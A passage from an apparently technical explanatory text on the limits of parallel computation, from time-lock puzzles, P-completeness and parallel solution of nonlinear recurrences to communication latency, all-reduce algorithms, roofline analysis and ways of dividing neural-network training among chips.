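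In 1999 Rivest published such a puzzle, LCS35, for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings with a 616-digit $n$. He intended it to take about 35 years, allowing for faster chips. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in April 2019 after about three and a half years of computation on an ordinary desktop processor. A team led by Simon Peffers was by then about to finish after two months on a chip it had configured for squaring.

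These times correspond to about 720,000 squarings per second for Fabrot and 15 million for Peffers's team. Neither divided the chain among processors. Squaring a 616-digit number involves many small multiplications that can run simultaneously, and the special chip used this to shorten each step without changing the number of steps.

No one has proved that repeated squaring needs a long chain of sequential steps, or that it is P-complete, so there may be a shortcut that works without the factors of the modulus. Its security as a time lock rests on decades of failure to find one.

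### What the theory leaves open

Nobody has proved that any P-complete problem lacks a fast parallel method, because nobody has proved that NC differs from P. According to Merrill and colleagues, it is not even known whether NC differs from much smaller classes of parallel problems. But a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would yield fast methods for a vast number of others for which people have also tried and failed to find one. This is good evidence that no such method exists, though a single algorithm could overturn it.

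The theory also concerns the worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel algorithm may handle most inputs that occur in practice, even if it fails on some. A circuit with a million gates and only 30 layers is an easy case of a P-complete problem.

A recurrence can sometimes also be split among processors if an approximate answer is enough. Suppose every step halves any error in the previous value, so that 30 steps shrink an initial error by a factor of about a billion. Each of a thousand processors could then take a different stretch of a long sequence, start with a guess 30 steps before that stretch, and reach it with a nearly correct value.

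A P-complete problem can still be solved much faster with parallel processors. To predict one cell of Rule 110 after 1,000 steps by direct simulation, a computer must update one cell in the last row, three in the row before, five in the row before that, and so on, for a total of a million updates. All the updates in a row can run at the same time, so the span is 1,000 and the speedup can reach 1,000. P-completeness implies only that the problem probably can't be solved in polylogarithmic time. Membership in NC, in turn, doesn't guarantee a practical method, since an algorithm that uses $n^2$ processors needs a trillion of them for a million inputs.

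### Solving nonlinear recurrences in parallel

Nonlinear recurrences have long been a standard example of a computation that seems to resist being split among processors. In a rule such as "square the previous value and add 1", the second value depends on the fourth power of the starting value, the third on its eighth power, and the twentieth on a power above a million. A formula that combines the steps soon becomes too complicated to write down. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, a Stanford dissertation (Gonzalez, 2026), traces this result to 1970s work by Laurent Hyafil and H. T. Kung, who showed that parallel processors speed up linear recurrences but in general cannot do the same for rules of this kind.

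Two groups found a way around the obstacle in 2023. One method, from *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length* (Lim, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), starts by guessing the entire sequence. At every position, it replaces the rule with its best straight-line approximation near the guess. This gives a linear recurrence, which the processors solve with the running-total method, and the solution becomes the next guess. The procedure is a form of Newton's method, which solves equations by repeating this kind of approximation.

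The table shows it applied to the rule $x_t = x_{t-1}^2/4 + 0.5$, starting from $x_0 = 0$, with zero as the first guess for every later value.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Iteration 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Iteration 2 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.578125 | 0.582031 |
| Iteration 3 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.579102 | 0.583839 |
| Exact value | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.579102 | 0.583840 |

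This is a waste of effort for four values, but for a thousand values, four iterations compute the whole sequence to within about two trillionths, and each iteration takes only about 20 rounds of combining steps.

Lim and colleagues used the method on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a list of numbers, called the state, after each item. On a GPU, the method ran up to about 1,000 times faster than step-by-step evaluation, and training could be more than ten times faster. The largest gains came with small states. If the state contains $n$ numbers, memory use grows with $n^2$ and the work with $n^3$, so a state ten times larger requires a thousand times as much work. Later versions leave out most of the interactions between the numbers in the state, which greatly reduces the work per iteration but usually increases the number of iterations.

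*Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (2024) proved that the method always converges in exact arithmetic, although Lim and colleagues had warned that it might not converge from a poor first guess. Each iteration makes at least one more value at the start of the sequence exactly right, as the table shows, so a sequence of $T$ values needs at most $T$ iterations. But if the method needs all $T$ iterations, it is slower than computing the values one by one.

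*Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) shows when far fewer iterations are enough. The number needed depends on whether a small error in the state grows or shrinks. Over $t$ steps, the error changes roughly in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. If $\lambda$ is negative (it is about −1.2 in the example above), errors fade and the system is predictable. The paper proves that processors can then compute the sequence in time proportional to $(\log T)^2$, provided that errors do not first grow by an amount that depends on $T$. One factor of $\log T$ comes from the running-total method and the other from the number of iterations.

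If $\lambda$ is positive, the system is chaotic. A tiny error in the first state leads to a completely different sequence, even if every later step follows the rule perfectly. The method measures the error in a guess by how well each value follows from the one before, so the measured error is tiny even though most of the sequence is wrong.

The tests covered nine chaotic systems over 30,000 steps, along with an "observer" of each one. An observer is a second system that takes in measurements of the first and continually corrects itself, which makes the observer predictable. The table shows four of the nine pairs.

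| System | $\lambda$ | Iterations | $\lambda$ of observer | Iterations for observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua's circuit | 0.02 | 697 | −1.37 | 14 |
| ABC flow | 0.16 | 4,243 | −0.08 | 3 |
| Rössler | 0.01 | 29,288 | −0.07 | 7 |
| Lorenz | 1.02 | 30,000 | −6.28 | 3 |

The sign of $\lambda$ separates the fast cases from the slow ones, but its size does not reliably predict how slow they are. Chua's circuit has a slightly larger $\lambda$ than the Rössler system but needs far fewer iterations. The observers rely on measurements of the chaotic system, so they are not a way to simulate chaos in parallel. In separate timings of recurrent networks on an H100 GPU, the method was about ten times faster than step-by-step evaluation for predictable networks and about ten times slower for unpredictable ones.

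Many useful recurrences are predictable, or designers can make them so. In *Parallelizing MCMC Across the Sequence Length* (2025), David Zoltowski and colleagues applied the method to Markov chain Monte Carlo, a widely used statistical technique that draws each random sample by modifying the previous one. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, this made the sampling about ten times faster. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) reports that the method and its variants still break down for systems that are unstable on average.

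This is consistent with the theory of P-completeness. Merrill and colleagues proved that nonlinear recurrent networks can solve P-complete problems if the number of digits in their state can grow as a fixed power of the input length. Unless NC equals P, no method can evaluate all such networks in polylogarithmic time.

The number of digits matters because a state with few digits has few possible values. A 20-bit state has about a million, so processors can list the outcome of a step for every one of them. The lists for two consecutive steps combine into one list of the same length, so the running-total method works even for a chaotic rule. But it does roughly a million times as much work as following only the sequence needed, and each additional bit doubles the work.

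## What communication between processors costs

Amdahl's, Gustafson's and Brent's formulas leave out the time a result takes to travel between processors, and the speed of light sets a minimum for that time. Light travels about 30 cm per nanosecond in a vacuum and about 20 cm in optical fibre. During one tick of a 3 GHz clock, a signal in fibre travels about 7 cm. It takes a microsecond to travel through a 200-metre cable across a data centre, and about 20 milliseconds to travel 4,000 km, roughly the distance from New York to Los Angeles.

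### Delays from chip to continent

Over short distances, electronics and software add far more delay than the signal's travel time. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) measured how long three Nvidia chips take to read a number from memory. Reading from the small memory next to the arithmetic units takes about 30 clock cycles, while reading from the chip's main memory takes 566 to 656.

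Sending data to another chip takes longer still. *Every μs Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026) calculated that a write from one Nvidia GB200 chip to another takes 0.792 microseconds, based on a test that bounced a single value back and forth between them. Travel through a two-metre cable accounts for perhaps 0.01 microseconds of that. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a delay of about 1 to 6 microseconds per hop between GPUs when they exchange data through NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, depending on how the library packages the data.

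The table converts clock ticks to time at 1.7 GHz. The last column shows how many operations an H100 could do in that time at its peak speed.

| Where the data comes from | Delay | Operations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory next to the arithmetic units | 0.02 µs | 17 million |
| The chip's main memory | 0.33–0.39 µs | 330–380 million |
| A neighbouring GB200 chip | 0.79 µs | 780 million |
| Another GPU, per hop, using NCCL | 1–6 µs | 1–6 billion |
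| 4,000 km away, by fibre | 20,000 µs | 20 trillion |

The figure for 4,000 km is calculated, and a real connection would be slower because cables take detours and the equipment along the route adds delays. A chip can hide much of its memory delay by requesting numbers well before it needs them, unless the next request depends on a result it doesn't have yet.

### The cost of a message

With $\alpha$ for latency, $\beta$ for bandwidth and $M$ for the size of the message, the formula for transfer time becomes

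$$T = \alpha + \frac{M}{\beta}$$

The two terms are equal when $M = \alpha\beta$. Latency dominates for much smaller messages and bandwidth for much larger ones.

*Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) lists a bandwidth of 900 billion bytes per second in each direction for the links between Nvidia B200 GPUs inside one computer, and 50 billion for each network card that connects the computer to others. With a latency of 0.8 microseconds inside the computer and 2 microseconds between computers, latency and transmission time are equal for messages of about 720 kilobytes and 100 kilobytes, respectively. If the connection between computers had the same bandwidth but ran across 4,000 km, they would be equal for a message of a gigabyte.

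### All-reduce in a ring or a tree

Many parallel programs repeatedly need an all-reduce, an operation that adds up the numbers held by all the processors and gives every processor the total. Each processor usually holds a long list of numbers, and the all-reduce adds the lists position by position.

In a ring all-reduce, each processor sends only to the next one in a circle. Suppose four GPUs each divide their list into quarters. GPU 1 sends its first quarter to GPU 2, which adds its own first quarter and passes the sum to GPU 3. GPU 3 does the same and passes the new sum to GPU 4. After three rounds, GPU 4 has the total for that quarter. Three more rounds carry the total to GPUs 1, 2 and 3. The other quarters go around the circle at the same time from different starting points, so every link is busy in every round.

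With $p$ processors, this takes $2(p-1)$ rounds, and each processor sends $1/p$ of its list in each round. Each processor therefore sends slightly less than two full lists in total, however many processors take part.

A tree all-reduce works like the pairwise sum of a million numbers. Processors send their numbers up the tree, each parent adds what it receives to its own, and the processor at the top sends the total back down. This takes about $2\log_2 p$ rounds. The processors at the bottom have no data to forward, so NCCL uses two trees at once. According to Hu and colleagues, no computer has to forward data in both.

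Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference*, give formulas for both methods. With one GPU per computer they become

$$T_{\text{ring}} = 2(p-1)\,\alpha + 2\,\frac{p-1}{p}\cdot\frac{M}{\beta}$$

$$T_{\text{tree}} \approx 2\log_2 p\;\alpha + 2\,\frac{p-1}{p}\cdot\frac{M}{\beta}$$

In practice the tree is often slower than the ring, although in theory it never should be, because the bandwidth terms are identical and the tree has far fewer rounds. Hu and colleagues timed both methods on 16 computers of the Swiss supercomputer Alps and found the tree faster for small messages and the ring faster for large ones. *SpCCL* (2026) reports that the ring was also faster on the American supercomputer Perlmutter, with lists of 50 and 512 megabytes.

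*The Life of a Token* (2026) attributes this to uneven traffic. A ring spreads the data evenly over all the links, but links near the top of a tree can become bottlenecks, so the tree uses less of the available bandwidth. The table shows how much even a small loss of bandwidth matters, assuming 1,024 GPUs, a latency of 2 microseconds and a bandwidth of 50 billion bytes per second.

| Size of each list | Ring | Tree, full bandwidth | Tree, 90% of bandwidth |
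|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes | 4.1 ms | 0.044 ms | 0.044 ms |
| 100 megabytes | 8.1 ms | 4.0 ms | 4.5 ms |
| 10 gigabytes | 404 ms | 400 ms | 444 ms |

If the tree reaches 90% of the bandwidth, the ring is faster for messages larger than about 900 megabytes. With 16 GPUs, where the ring needs 30 rounds instead of 2,046, it is faster than the tree above about 11 megabytes. There is no fixed message size at which to switch, and NCCL chooses a method for each exchange based on the message size and the layout of the machine.

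The wiring between processors can also change which method is faster. In recursive doubling, another method with few rounds, each processor swaps sums with a partner one place away, then two, then four, and so on. *SHORTCUT* (2025) simulated this on 16 GPUs wired in a fixed ring and found it at least 1.2 times slower than a ring all-reduce, even for 32-kilobyte messages. Messages to distant partners passed through all the links in between and delayed each other. But the simulation set the startup delay of each message to zero, which favours the ring all-reduce because it sends more messages one after another.

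If a switch lets every chip write directly into the memory of every other, one round of communication is enough. Each chip sends its whole list to all the others, then adds up what it receives. With eight chips, each chip sends seven lists' worth of data instead of 1.75, so this method makes sense only for short lists. Shen and colleagues calculated a minimum time of 1.404 microseconds on GB200 chips, for one write to another chip and two accesses to on-chip memory of 0.306 microseconds each. They call this hardware limit the "speed of light". Their software took an average of 2.37 microseconds for small messages on four chips, compared with 11.0 for NCCL's ring.

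### When more processors make a job slower

Suppose a job takes $W$ seconds on one processor, and $p$ processors can share the work evenly. They then combine their results in pairs, and each round takes $a$ seconds. The job takes

$$T(p) = \frac{W}{p} + a\log_2 p$$

The first term shrinks as processors join and the second grows. One more processor saves about $W/p^2$ seconds of computing and adds about $a/(p\ln 2)$ seconds of communication. These are equal at

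$$p = \frac{W\ln 2}{a} \approx 0.69\,\frac{W}{a}$$

Adding processors beyond this number slows the job down, which engineers call parallel slowdown. For $W = 1$ second and $a = 10$ microseconds, the best number of processors is about 69,000 and the speedup is about 5,700. If $a$ is 10 milliseconds, the time a signal takes to travel about 2,000 km through fibre, the best number is about 69 and the speedup is about 13.

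| Processors | Speedup, $a$ = 10 µs | Speedup, $a$ = 10 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| 69 | 68.7 | 13.2 |
| 1,000 | 909 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 4,290 | 7.5 |
| 69,000 | 5,710 | 6.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,990 | 5.0 |

With the longer delay, ten thousand processors are no faster than ten.

Running the job as fast as possible wastes most of the processors' time. With the shorter delay, the fastest run uses 69,000 processors and takes 175 microseconds, only 14 of which are spent computing. Ten thousand processors achieve three quarters of that speedup with about a seventh of the hardware, so anyone paying for the machine would buy far fewer than 69,000.

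If one processor collected the results one at a time instead, the second term would be about $a \times p$. With a delay of 10 microseconds, the speedup would peak at only 158, with 316 processors.

Singhania and colleagues measured this kind of slowdown on Perlmutter with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. They ran a fixed batch of prompts on 4 to 32 GPUs. When they split the arithmetic of every layer among all the GPUs, adding GPUs shortened the run up to about 16 GPUs. Beyond that, the time stayed nearly the same or rose. For long answers, the time spent on communication grew about 1.6-fold from 8 to 16 GPUs, which offset the time saved on computing.

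### Operations per byte

A single chip has a communication problem of its own, because numbers have to travel between its memory and its arithmetic units. How much this matters depends on the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does for each byte it moves. If $I$ is the intensity and $B$ the memory bandwidth, the roofline model gives the highest speed the chip can reach:

$$\text{FLOP/s} = \min(\text{peak},\; I \times B)$$

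The name comes from the graph, which rises in a straight line and then goes flat at the chip's peak. For the H100, the line flattens at about 295 operations per byte, which is 989 trillion FLOP/s divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second.

Summing a million two-byte numbers takes half an operation per byte, which limits the H100 to 0.17% of its peak. Multiplying two $n$ by $n$ tables of two-byte numbers takes about $2n^3$ operations but moves only $6n^2$ bytes if each number crosses once. That is $n/3$ operations per byte, so the chip can reach its peak once $n$ is about 900. A neural-network layer can fall anywhere between these cases, depending on how many lists of inputs it processes together. With one list, the chip reads each two-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition, or about one operation per byte. With 300 lists, it uses each weight 300 times per read. This is a large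 part of why text generation, which produces one token at a time, uses GPUs so differently from training.

The same calculation applies to a network. An H100 connected to a network card that carries 50 billion bytes per second must do almost 20,000 operations for every byte it sends, or it will spend more time communicating than computing.

The number of operations a chip must perform per byte to reach its peak speed has risen over time. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, had a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and read 0.9 trillion bytes per second, so it needed about 139 operations per byte. The later H100 had eight times the peak arithmetic speed but less than four times the memory bandwidth. Smaller transistors let manufacturers fit more arithmetic units into the same area, but data from outside has to enter through connections that lie mostly along the chip's edges. Doubling the width of a square chip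 quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its edges. Long wires also gain little speed when transistors shrink, and moving each bit along them takes energy.

The roofline is an upper limit, and real programs often stay below it. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, note that roofline models oversimplify how a chip uses its memory. In their tests of the newer B200, the arithmetic units ran at 96 to 99% of their theoretical peak when they had enough data. They concluded that the main bottlenecks are memory bandwidth and the overhead of starting each program on the chip. Two of their tables disagree on the absolute speeds by a factor of two or more, which makes the percentages less reliable, but the conclusion fits the roofline calculation.

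### Two tests of the same supercomputers

TOP500, a project that ranks supercomputers twice a year, publishes results from two tests that differ greatly in arithmetic intensity. High Performance Linpack (HPL) solves a huge system of equations in which every unknown can appear in every equation. For $n$ unknowns, it does about $\tfrac{2}{3}n^3$ operations on $n^2$ numbers, or about $\tfrac{2}{3}n$ operations per number, so the processors can do a lot of work between exchanges of data.

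High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) also solves equations, but each equation contains only a few unknowns. For example, the temperature at one point of a grid may depend only on the neighbouring points. Each stored number takes up eight bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is at most a quarter of an operation per byte. The processors also have to exchange values with their neighbours and repeatedly add up totals across the whole machine. Tom's Hardware describes this workload as closer to real scientific programs.

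The table calculates each machine's share of its theoretical peak from the June 2026 results in TOP500 (2026) and TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

| Machine | Peak (quadrillion FLOP/s) | HPL, share of peak | HPCG, share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,736 | 80% | 0.8% |
| El Capitan (US) | 2,821 | 64% | 0.6% |
| Frontier (US) | 2,056 | 66% | 0.7% |
| Aurora (US) | 1,980 | 51% | 0.3% |
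| Fugaku (Japan) | 537 | 82% | 3.0% |

The top ten machines and their performance did not change in the November 2026 Top500 list, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

Fugaku has less than a fifth of El Capitan's peak FLOP/s, yet it reaches 92% of El Capitan's speed on HPCG. It ranks ninth on HPL and third on HPCG, ahead of Frontier. Peak FLOP/s is therefore a poor basis for choosing a machine for this kind of problem.

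The low HPCG shares are probably due more to memory than to the network. At a quarter of an operation per byte, an H100 can do at most 0.84 trillion FLOP/s, just over 1% of its peak of 67 trillion for eight-byte numbers. This limit is already close to the shares in the table, and it doesn't include any time spent on communication. HPCG and HPL are extreme cases, and many programs fall between them.

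### What can shorten the wait, and what cannot

Processors can save time by computing while data is on its way. NCCL, for example, divides its buffers into slots, usually eight, so that a GPU can add up one piece of a list while it sends another. If computing and communicating overlap completely, the job takes as long as the slower of the two instead of their sum, so overlap can at most halve the time on a given number of processors. It can also change how many processors are worth using. In the example with $W = 1$ second and a delay of 10 microseconds, complete overlap would raise the maximum speedup from 5,700 to about 7,700 and reach it with a ninth of the processors. But overlap requires work that doesn't depend on the missing data. Processors adding up a single list have no such work, because they can't combine their partial sums before finishing them.

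Sending the same data in fewer, larger messages also saves time. With a latency of 2 microseconds per message and a bandwidth of 50 billion bytes per second, a thousand one-kilobyte messages sent one after another take about 2,020 microseconds, while a single message with all the data takes about 22 microseconds. But the receiver may have to wait for the whole large message before it can use any of it. Hu and colleagues compare the three compromises between quick delivery and high bandwidth that NCCL offers.

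| NCCL protocol | How it sends data | Delay per hop | Share of peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 4 bytes plus a 4-byte "data is ready" flag | about 1 µs | 25–50% |
| LL128 | 120 bytes plus an 8-byte flag | about 2 µs | about 95% |
| Simple | Large chunks | about 6 µs | close to 100% |

Between computers, the two protocols with flags were fastest for messages under 64 kilobytes. For messages of around a gigabyte, they were much slower than the other protocols because the receiver had to check millions of flags.

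Better software can save a lot of time on existing hardware. Many all-reduce programs make all the chips wait for each other at fixed points, and Shen and colleagues measured each wait at more than a microsecond. They removed the waits by sending a flag with the data or by having the receiver watch for a change in its memory. Singhania and colleagues wrote an all-reduce that adds up the numbers inside each computer, then uses recursive doubling between computers. For messages of up to two megabytes, it was up to 3.6 times faster than NCCL, and one large language model using it finished a batch of long answers up to 1.72 times faster.

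Networks can also do some of the arithmetic. Some of Nvidia's switches add up the numbers passing through them, so less data has to travel. Storing each number in fewer bits also reduces the data moved, but it can make the results less accurate. When Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran reduced the weights of the language model Mistral-7B from 16 bits to 4, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 8%.

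None of these methods shortens the distance. Inside a rack, a write to another chip takes about 80 times as long as the signal needs to cross two metres of cable, so engineers still have a lot of delay to remove. Over 4,000 km, almost all of the 20 milliseconds is the signal's travel time. Light in a vacuum would take 13 milliseconds, so a perfect cable could save only about a third. If a job needs a thousand exchanges over that distance, and each must wait for the one before, it will spend at least 13 seconds waiting, even with infinitely fast chips and unlimited bandwidth. The only ways to reduce that time are to make fewer exchanges or to put the processors closer together.

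## How neural network training is divided among chips

Chips training a large model must exchange data frequently, because a single chip can neither hold the model nor do the arithmetic fast enough. Lockwood's *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier* lists what a training program typically stores for every weight. The weight and its gradient take two bytes each. A more precise copy of the weight takes four, as does each of two running averages that determine the size of the next update. The total is 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 10 billion weights needs 160 GB, twice the memory of an H100.

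Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens therefore takes about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or almost five years on one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed.

Engineers have four basic ways to divide this work, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) argue in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that there are no others. A single multiplication of two tables can be divided only by splitting its data or its weights. Separate multiplications can go to different chips layer by layer or, in some models, within the same layer.

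The examples below use a model with 10 billion weights in 40 layers, where each layer passes 4,500 numbers per token to the next. A gradient step on a batch of 4 million tokens takes $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. One chip running at 400 trillion FLOP/s would need 600 seconds for each step.

### Data parallelism

Data parallelism is the arrangement from the earlier example with 128 GPUs: every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch, and one all-reduce per step adds up the gradients. With $N$ weights and $p$ chips, each chip receives

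$$2N\,\frac{p-1}{p} \approx 2N$$

numbers. For 10 billion weights and two-byte gradients, that is about 40 GB per step, or 0.8 seconds at 50 GB per second. The table assumes that the chips do not compute while they exchange data.

| Chips | Computing | Exchange | Whole step | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 s | 0 s | 600 s | 1 |
| 10 | 60 s | 0.72 s | 60.7 s | 9.9 |
| 100 | 6 s | 0.79 s | 6.8 s | 88 |
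| 1,000 | 0.6 s | 0.80 s | 1.4 s | 429 |

Adding chips shortens the computing but not the exchange of gradients, so the speedup cannot exceed 750. Overlapping the two can bring the speedup closer to that limit. The backward pass starts with the last layer, so the chips can send that layer's gradients while they work on earlier layers. On 1,000 chips, this would cut the step to about one second.

A larger batch gives each chip more work to do between exchanges with other chips. But beyond a point called the critical batch size, increasing the batch further only slightly reduces the number of training steps needed.

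In fully sharded data parallelism, chips that lack the memory for a full copy of the model each store a slice of every layer. Each chip collects the rest of a layer's weights just before using them and discards them afterwards. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) puts the traffic at 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism, because the weights travel once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. In the example, that is 60 GB instead of 40 GB. If a chip processes its share of the batch in several pieces, it normally has to collect the weights again for each piece.

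### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism gives each chip a slice of every layer's weights. Suppose eight chips share two simple layers. In the first layer, each chip computes an eighth of the outputs. These are the inputs it needs for its slice of the second layer, so the chips exchange nothing between the layers. In the second layer, each chip computes only a partial sum for every output, so an all-reduce must then add these sums across the chips.

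Large language models usually consist of transformer layers. Each contains an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a pair of simple layers. Both parts end in an all-reduce in the forward pass, and the backward pass adds two more per layer, for a total of 160 in the 40-layer example.

Suppose 512 chips form 64 groups of eight, and each group processes 62,500 tokens per step. Each chip then computes for 1.2 seconds and receives about 160 GB from the others in its group. This exchange takes 0.17 seconds over the links inside some of Nvidia's machines, which run at 900 GB per second, but would take more than three seconds over the 50 GB per second network.

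Overlapping communication with computation does little to speed up tensor parallelism. Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues (2024) explain in *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* that each part of a layer needs the output of the part before it. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism within groups of chips that have very fast links. In the machines used by Fan and colleagues, these groups contain up to 72 GPUs. Lockwood reports that in tests on the Frontier supercomputer, the speed per GPU halved as soon as a layer's weights were spread beyond such a group. Cutting a layer into thinner slices also means that each chip does fewer operations per byte it reads from memory.

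When a layer is split among chips, widening it reduces communication relative to computing, because the arithmetic grows with the square of the width while the data sent between chips grows only in proportion to it. For a hypothetical model with 100 trillion weights and layers 244,224 numbers wide, Gherghescu and colleagues calculated that sharing each layer among 18 chips would require about 8 milliseconds of tensor-parallel communication for 133 milliseconds of computing in the forward pass.

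### Pipeline parallelism

In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its results to the next chip. At each boundary between stages, the example model sends 4,500 numbers per token forwards and the same number back. This is about 18 kilobytes per token, compared with 2.5 megabytes for the eight-way tensor division.

If the whole batch moves through the stages together, only one stage works at a time while the others wait. Engineers therefore split the batch into micro-batches, so the first stage can start on the second micro-batch while the second stage processes the first.

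With $k$ stages and $m$ micro-batches, the last stage waits $k-1$ turns for its first micro-batch and then works for $m$ turns. The backward pass follows the same pattern in reverse, so each stage is idle for

$$\frac{k-1}{m+k-1}$$

of the time.

| Micro-batches | Idle time, 8 stages | Idle time, 32 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 97% |
| 8 | 47% | 79% |
| 32 | 18% | 49% |
| 128 | 5% | 19% |

Splitting a fixed batch into more micro-batches reduces the time chips spend waiting, but it makes each micro-batch smaller. A chip reads its weights from memory again for each micro-batch, so it does less arithmetic per byte read. The number of layers also limits the number of stages.

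Better schedules can fill much of the idle time. In one, each chip holds several separate groups of layers, and every micro-batch passes through the chips several times. With four groups per chip, 8 stages and 32 micro-batches, the idle time falls from 18% to 5%, but the chips make about four times as many handovers. Another schedule, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph credit to Qi and colleagues, splits the backward pass in two. Earlier stages need only the error signal, so a chip can send that first and calculate the gradients of its own weights when it would otherwise be idle. This can remove the idle time entirely, but takes about twice as much memory.

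These formulas assume that all stages take equally long. Fan and colleagues tested a four-stage pipeline on a shortened version of the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The formula gave 4.5% idle time, but the first stage spent 29% of each step on transfers and waiting, because the last stage had 20% more computing to do than the average stage.

### Expert parallelism

Mixture-of-experts models can be divided in a fourth way. Many of their layers contain a set of alternative sub-networks, called experts, which can be placed on different chips. A small router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in such a layer and uses eight per token, so a token passes through 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights.

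Expert parallelism places the experts in each mixture-of-experts layer on different chips. The chips send each token's activations to its chosen experts and then collect the results. A token that uses eight experts goes to at most eight chips, so the traffic per chip stops growing as the group gets larger.

The number of experts and the number of tokens each one receives limit how far the experts can be divided among chips. With few tokens per expert, a chip does little arithmetic for each weight it reads. Routers may also send more tokens to some experts than to others, and the other chips then wait for the chip with the busiest expert.

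| Division | What a chip holds | What it sends | How often | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole model | Gradients | Once per step | Batch size, memory |
| Tensor | A slice of every layer | Partial sums | Several times per layer | Fast links, width of layers |
| Pipeline | A few whole layers | Results for the next stage | Once per stage and micro-batch, each way | Number of layers and micro-batches |
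| Expert | Some of the experts | Tokens' numbers, there and back | In every layer with experts | Number of experts, uneven routing |

### Why engineers combine the divisions

Falcon-180B's developers combined these methods to train the 2023 language model, which has 180 billion weights. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, they used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on $64 \times 8 \times 8 = 4{,}096$ chips.

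With data parallelism alone, each chip would need 2.9 TB of memory at 16 bytes per weight and would receive 720 GB of gradients per step. Adding pipeline and tensor parallelism leaves each chip with 1/64 of the weights, so it needs 45 GB of memory and receives about 11 GB of gradients per step, plus the traffic that those two methods add.

Total traffic grows roughly in proportion to the number of data-parallel copies or pipeline stages, and with the square root of the number of tensor slices. The number of chips is the product of all three. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that if total traffic were all that mattered, a very large cluster with 16 times as many chips should have twice as many copies, twice as many stages and four times as many slices. In practice, the speed of the links matters as much as total traffic, so engineers put the most frequent exchanges on the fastest connections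 and send the gradients over the slowest.

Pipelines are not always necessary. Fan and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 2 trillion weights on 12,288 GB300 chips without pipeline stages. Each chip in a group of 64 stored a slice of the ordinary weights, and the group collected the slices shortly before each multiplication that needed them. On 256 to 1,024 chips, their method trained the shortened DeepSeek model 27 to 31% faster than a pipeline design, but used 29 to 48% more memory.

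*Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, 2025) found that a system with fewer GPUs and more memory on each could outperform one with more GPUs when communication was the bottleneck, but only after careful tuning.

### How much of a chip's speed survives

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum FLOP/s that goes into useful arithmetic. Gherghescu and colleagues (2024) wrote that earlier work had reached only 40 to 60% of capacity on large clusters. Among more recent tests, the largest run with a measured speed is Meta's, on 98,000 H100s. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports about 450 trillion FLOP/s per chip for that run. This is about 45% of the peak for 16-bit numbers, but only 23% if the run used 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high.

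Tests that vary the number of chips are more informative about scaling. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 7 billion weights using fully sharded data parallelism. When they went from 128 to 2,048 H100s and kept the work per chip constant, the speed per chip fell by 37%, so 16 times as many chips did only about ten times as much work per second. Each chip's power use fell by only 6%, so each token took about 50% more electricity.

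Utilisation fell further when the batch size was fixed, from 40% on 16 chips to under 15% on 256. But the batch contained only about 130,000 tokens, far fewer than in a large training run, so each chip had very little computation to do.

*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes a test on the Aurora supercomputer, whose GPUs are made up of separate tiles. The table compares these results with those from Nvidia.

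| Test | Chips | Batch | Speed per chip, compared with the smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues | 128 to 2,048 | Grows with the cluster | 63% |
| Fernandez and colleagues | 16 to 256 | Fixed | Under 38% |
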